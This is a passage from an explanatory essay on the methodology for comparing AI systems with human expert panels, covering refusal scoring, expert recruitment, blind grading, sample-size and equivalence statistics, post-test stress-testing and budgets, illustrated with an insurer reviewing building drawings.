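The organisers then keep the machine unchanged throughout the contest. Libratus's developers patched it every night, and DeepMind sent a different AlphaStar agent into each game, so a single score covered several versions of the machine. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often keep the inner workings secret and outsiders may be unable to separate the parts. They acknowledge that the score then depends partly on the software around the model, as it did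 on ARC-AGI-3. The verdict should therefore name that software and the spending limit too.

Some tuning before the test is fair. NAAIMES notes that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model can do, and recommends that evaluators record each change and its effect. The organisers can tune the system on practice drawings, give the engineers the same drawings to practise on, and then keep the system unchanged during the test.

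They also need a rule for refusals, because AI systems sometimes decline tasks that look dangerous. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks relevant to security, corrected the models' scores for refusals and flagged any result where a model had refused at least half the time. A system that refuses half its tasks and solves 80% of the rest scores 80% if refusals don't count and 40% if they count as failures. The insurer should count them as failures, since nobody has checked the drawings that the system refused.

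### Recruiting and paying the panel

The biologists who provided the human scores for *ABC-Bench* had doctorates or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work, and at least two years of programming in Python. The researchers checked their CVs. Each biologist had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each task they finished. The researchers told them not to use AI, then checked whether they had by taking screenshots and comparing their answers with those of AI models.

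With a flat fee, engineers earn as much for a careless answer as for a careful one. The insurer could add a bonus for each fault an engineer finds, which would reward care without making the engineers compete. A prize for the best engineer would create the same incentive to gamble that exists in forecasting tournaments.

The experts' preparation matters too. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks people and models to predict the results of scientific experiments, matched each expert to tasks in the right subfield, so that biologists, for example, weren't compared with models on physics questions. Like the models, the experts answered once from their own knowledge and again after reading background material. This gives scores for the same people with and without help, which would have been useful in the comparison of MAI-DxO with physicians. But because the experts always read the material before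 their second attempt, some of any improvement may come from having more time to think.

For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, researchers paid each of 24 experts to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. Each expert then directed the same AI programmer, Opus 4.8, with fixed limits on time and computing. This kept typing speed and coding skill from affecting a test of scientific judgement.

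People who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. METR ran into this problem when measuring how much AI speeds up software developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers were declining to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so losing them would make its benefit look smaller. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which the researchers believe changed who took part.

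A ban on AI could have a similar effect on the insurer's panel by leaving it with engineers who rarely use AI. They might be better or worse than their colleagues at checking drawings by hand. The organisers could add a second group of engineers who use their normal tools, including AI. The insurer could then also learn whether the system working alone is any better than an engineer who uses it.

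### Separate work and blind grading

Each engineer and the machine should check the same drawings separately, with the same instructions and answer format, so nobody loses a point because a rival pressed a buzzer first. Equal instructions don't remove every difference that Canaan and colleagues describe, such as fatigue, so testers still have to report the test conditions.

Using the same drawings for both sides also makes the result more precise, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. If each side passes 60% of the time on separate sets, the organisers need about 738 sets per side to estimate the difference to within 5 percentage points. If both sides check the same sets and get different results on only a fifth of them, about 311 sets are enough.

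The organisers can mark the drawings against a list of hidden faults, but written reports and research need human graders. For *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), researchers paid people who had or were studying for doctorates £150 per task to rank three or six attempts by AI agents at reproducing a published result. The graders had to justify each ranking and suggest a correct method themselves, which makes it harder to rank attempts by how polished they look.

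When human and machine work is mixed, the organisers should remove names and standardise the layout. They can then ask graders to guess which work came from the machine. If the graders are right much more than half the time, their marks may reflect what they think of machines. NAAIMES says evaluators who use automatic grading should compare it with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a computer can easily score. For example, a program could count the faults that the insurer's reviewers found but might miss that a builder couldn't understand their explanations.

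Organisers then combine each side's results using the same rule. *TasteVal* had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as the human baseline. That baseline is a reasonable target for an ambitious system, but hard to reach with a single run. *ABC-Bench* makes a more even comparison, between each model's average over ten runs and the average expert. Organisers who prefer the panel's median or union score should calculate the machine's score in the same way, from the same number of attempts.

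### How many tasks?

On each task, the organisers subtract the expert's score from the machine's. If these differences have a standard deviation of s across n tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference extends

1.96 × s / √n

to each side of the result. With pass-or-fail tasks, s is about 0.45 when the two sides get different results on a fifth of them. Sixty tasks then give a margin of ±11 percentage points. A margin of ±5 needs (1.96 × 0.45 / 0.05)² ≈ 311 tasks.

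If the machine led by 4 points after 60 tasks, its true advantage could be anywhere from −7 to +15 points. If it had the same lead after 311 tasks, the range would be −1 to +9, which still doesn't show that the machine is better.

Running the machine several times on each task can reduce the number of tasks needed. Suppose a quarter of the variance in the differences, about 0.05 out of 0.20, arises because the machine gives different answers to the same drawings. Averaging ten runs would remove nine tenths of that quarter, and about 242 tasks would be enough for a margin of ±5. The gain depends on how inconsistent the machine is. NIST found that a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, but gave more consistent answers to each question in one set than in the other.

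Tasks also need to be a fair sample of the work. Picking the drawings that engineers find hardest wouldn't necessarily produce a hard test for the machine. On a set of graduate-level science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between question writers' difficulty ratings and the difficulty for language models. The insurer would do better to draw houses at random from its own files and hide faults in proportion to how often they occur.

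### Experts are a sample too

The margin of ±11 applies only to the engineers on the panel. The insurer wants to know about engineers in general, and twelve of them could easily be better or worse than average. If T is the number of tasks, E is the number of experts and each expert does an equal share, the standard error becomes

√(s²/T + σ²/E),

where σ is the standard deviation of the experts' true pass rates. The table assumes that s is still 0.45 and σ is 0.15, so that many engineers are 15 points or more from the average.

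| Tasks | Engineers | Margin for this panel | Margin for engineers in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | ±11 | ±14 |
| 60 | 60 | ±11 | ±12 |
| 311 | 12 | ±5 | ±10 |
| 311 | 69 | ±5 | ±6 |
| 622 | 69 | ±4 | ±5 |

With twelve engineers, the margin for engineers in general would stay above ±8 however many drawings they checked.

METR's time horizons show how much human measurements can matter, because they depend on how long people take to do each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to include uncertainty in the human times, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a one-hour horizon could become 26 minutes or 2.3 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

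The trend was much more reliable than the individual horizons, since their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error in the human times that affects every model equally cancels out when models are compared with each other but not when a model is compared with people, so comparing a model with a panel needs more care than ranking machines. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks, which would also affect the trend.

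### What counts as a tie

Claudico's "statistical tie" was a failure to find a difference, which doesn't show that two sides are equal. An *equivalence test* requires evidence that any difference is small. The organisers choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, called the equivalence margin. They declare the sides equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Suppose a difference of less than 10 percentage points wouldn't affect the insurer's decision. The table gives the verdict for five possible results.

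| 95% interval for machine minus engineers | Verdict |
|---|---|
| +3 to +25 | The machine is better |
| +1 to +9 | The machine is better, but too slightly to matter |
| −4 to +6 | The two are equivalent |
| −7 to +15 | The machine is at least nearly as good |
| −15 to +7 | Undecided |

The fourth verdict comes from a one-sided version called a non-inferiority test, which requires only that the machine is not worse by more than the margin. This is often the right test for "as good as", because buyers rarely object if the machine is better.

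The 60-task study could never show equivalence by this rule, because its 95% interval extends 11 points each way and wouldn't fit inside a 10-point margin even if both sides scored the same. Many statisticians use a 90% interval for equivalence tests, which limits the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. Using one here would help very little, since the two sides would still have to score within half a point of each other to pass. With 311 tasks and the 95% interval, two equally good sides would pass about 95% of the time, at least if the claim is only about the engineers on the panel.

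A poorly chosen margin can make the test meaningless. With a margin of 40 points, a machine that passed 45% of the time could count as equivalent to engineers who passed 70% of the time. The insurer should base the margin on the cost of missed faults and publish it before collecting any data, along with the rules for handling refusals, late answers and experts who drop out. Choosing any of these afterwards is dangerous for the same reason as choosing AIVAT's value function afterwards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting AI tests, includes an analysis plan that evaluators write before the test, a pilot to check the human baseline, and checks that outsiders can verify.

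### Curves and attacks

A single average can hide a lot, so the organisers should also report the median, the results for each type of fault and the machine's rank among the engineers. Burnell and colleagues suggest reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms. They are wary of using the top human score as the standard because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

The organisers can also record each side's answer after 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, along with the cost so far. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how to use such a curve to compare times instead of scores. METR randomly assigned people to work with the AI model Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight. An employer may find "the same result in a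 little over half the time" easier to use than a difference in points.

The experts should try to break the system only after the main test. The organisers give a few engineers a frozen copy, its past answers, a couple of weeks and a bonus for each kind of drawing it reliably gets wrong. Other engineers then attempt new drawings of that kind, to confirm that the failures come from the system and not from impossible drawings. The organisers should report the result separately from the main score.

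This step is worthwhile because random tasks often miss rare flaws. If a weakness affects 1% of drawings, a test with 60 random sets will contain no example of it 55% of the time. When an example appears, it looks like one ordinary mistake among several. KataGo's weakness survived years of public play for much the same reason.

### What evaluators do in practice

Few comparisons follow all of these steps. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman for NIST's AI centre, states that many evaluations lack a relevant human baseline and lists how to choose a suitable one as an open question in the field.

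Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part in the human baseline, how they were recruited, their qualifications and which resources they could use. Developers must also justify using anything other than the mean human score, unless they treat the model's results in the same way. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical.

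Developers did not consistently meet these modest requests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Each company included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared in only some places, and a few appeared in none of the reports. The paper suggests that the companies could improve a good deal just by copying one another's best practices.

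The 2026 guidance is more detailed about automated tests than about experts. NAAIMES says that human baselines should be statistically robust, but leaves expert assessment and uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's work, outside its scope. NIST requested comments on a draft about automated testing in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In November, it requested comments on a draft about uplift in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with a deadline of 22 February. An organiser who wants to compare a system with a panel still has to combine advice from several documents.

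### A tournament with drafted teammates

Another approach is to put people and machines on the same teams. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents played 24 games. Each team had up to three people and two agents. On some questions, any person or agent could buzz in, and teams could mute an agent that kept getting answers wrong. On others, the people discussed the question and gave an initial answer, then saw their two agents' suggestions and gave a final one.

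Teams chose their agents in a *serpentine draft*. The lowest-scoring team picked first and the highest-scoring team last, then the order reversed for the second round. With four teams and eight agents, the weakest team would get the first and eighth picks, and the strongest would get the fourth and fifth.

This balances the teams only if the best agents stand out. Suppose the agents answer 80%, 73%, 66%, 59%, 52%, 45%, 38% and 31% of questions correctly, and the teams pick them in that order. Each team's two scores add up to 111, so the draft doesn't help the weakest team. If the best agent scores 80% and the others run from 60% down to 48% in steps of two, the weakest team's scores add up to 128 and every other team's to 110.

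The draft, like Shin Jin-seo's two-stone handicap, can make a contest closer and more enjoyable, but it also makes the result a less reliable measure of who knows most. But the tournament aimed to rank teams on both their knowledge and their use of AI. It also recorded answers at each stage, so it's possible to separate the contributions.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| The people, before seeing the agents' answers | 42.8% |
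| One of the team's two agents, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two agents | 77.6% |
| The people or at least one agent | 81.2% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams' final answers scored slightly higher than the union score. Teams occasionally chose the wrong answer, but they also worked out some answers that neither they nor their agents had given at first.

The gap between 42.8% and 59.4% is weaker evidence that the agents knew more than the players. The players' first answer earned no points and they could replace it a moment later, so they had little reason to work hard on a difficult question. The question writers had also targeted known weaknesses of both people and AI, and the agents used models such as GPT-4.1 that are now well out of date. Awarding points for the players' unaided first answers as well would have made the comparison fairer with almost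 no extra effort.

### Objections

Good experts are scarce and expensive. One human attempt at each of 311 tasks would cost about $62,000 at the $200 per task that *ABC-Bench* offered, or about $577,000 at the $1,855 that METR paid for an eight-hour attempt in 2024. Graders add to the cost. Someone who ranked eight sets of work for *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* would have earned £1,450, including bonuses. These sums are small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, but many universities and charities can't afford them. Evaluators who can't pay for enough experts have good reason to make a narrower claim instead of a broad one based on weak evidence.

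Another objection is that tasks lose their value once they leak. If a tenth of the drawings have leaked and the machine passes all of those instead of its usual 60%, its score rises by 4 points. Adding more drawings from the same source won't remove the bias. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST is setting up tests with data exclusive to the programme. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the tests will start with models that handle images as well as text. Cohn describes an older solution, a video-game competition in which programs must play ten new games known only to the organisers. The insurer can similarly hide new faults in new drawings for each test.

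A secret test can still be too easy to show which side is better. If the engineers and the machine both pass 98% of the time, they will look equivalent, even if the machine would do far better on harder buildings. A pilot should show whether both sides have room to score higher. If they don't, the organisers need harder tasks, a shorter time limit or a claim that applies only to easy work.

A stronger objection is that live contests can reveal things that a study with fixed tasks cannot. Gor and colleagues found that when a team's two agents disagreed, the rate at which teams chose the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. A single session with each player would have missed this improvement. Contests also persuade people who don't read statistical results, and Cohn notes that they attract researchers and encourage them to learn from failures.

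Organisers can base the verdict on a private test, then hold a public match and announce both results. They can also study how the experts adapt by giving them several sessions against the same version of the machine and reporting each session's score.

According to Cohn, Shieber wants prize judges to follow the spirit of the rules rather than the letter. This conflicts with using a published decision rule, which is useful because nobody can reinterpret it later. The first program to beat KataGo by making it pass too early supports Shieber's view. The best compromise is probably to always report the result under the published rule, but let the judges withhold a prize or add an explanation if someone won through a loophole.

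### On a small budget

Much of the protocol requires almost no resources. Even students can state their claim, freeze the machine, publish their decision rule, hide the source of each answer from the graders, avoid offering a first-place prize, and treat both sides' attempts alike. Recording answers at several times requires only a form.

The insurer pays per attempt, so $12,000 would cover 60 attempts at $200 each. It should spread them across as many engineers as it can recruit, since 60 engineers with one set of drawings each give a margin of ±12, compared with ±14 for twelve engineers with five sets each. A study of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 17 points. It can therefore show that a machine is far better or far worse than engineers, but not that they are equivalent, so the insurer should be prepared to announce a verdict of "undecided".

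The attack phase can be as small as two engineers working for a weekend. If they find a kind of drawing that fools the system every time, that result counts no matter how small the search was. But if they find nothing, the insurer has learned very little about whether such a drawing exists.
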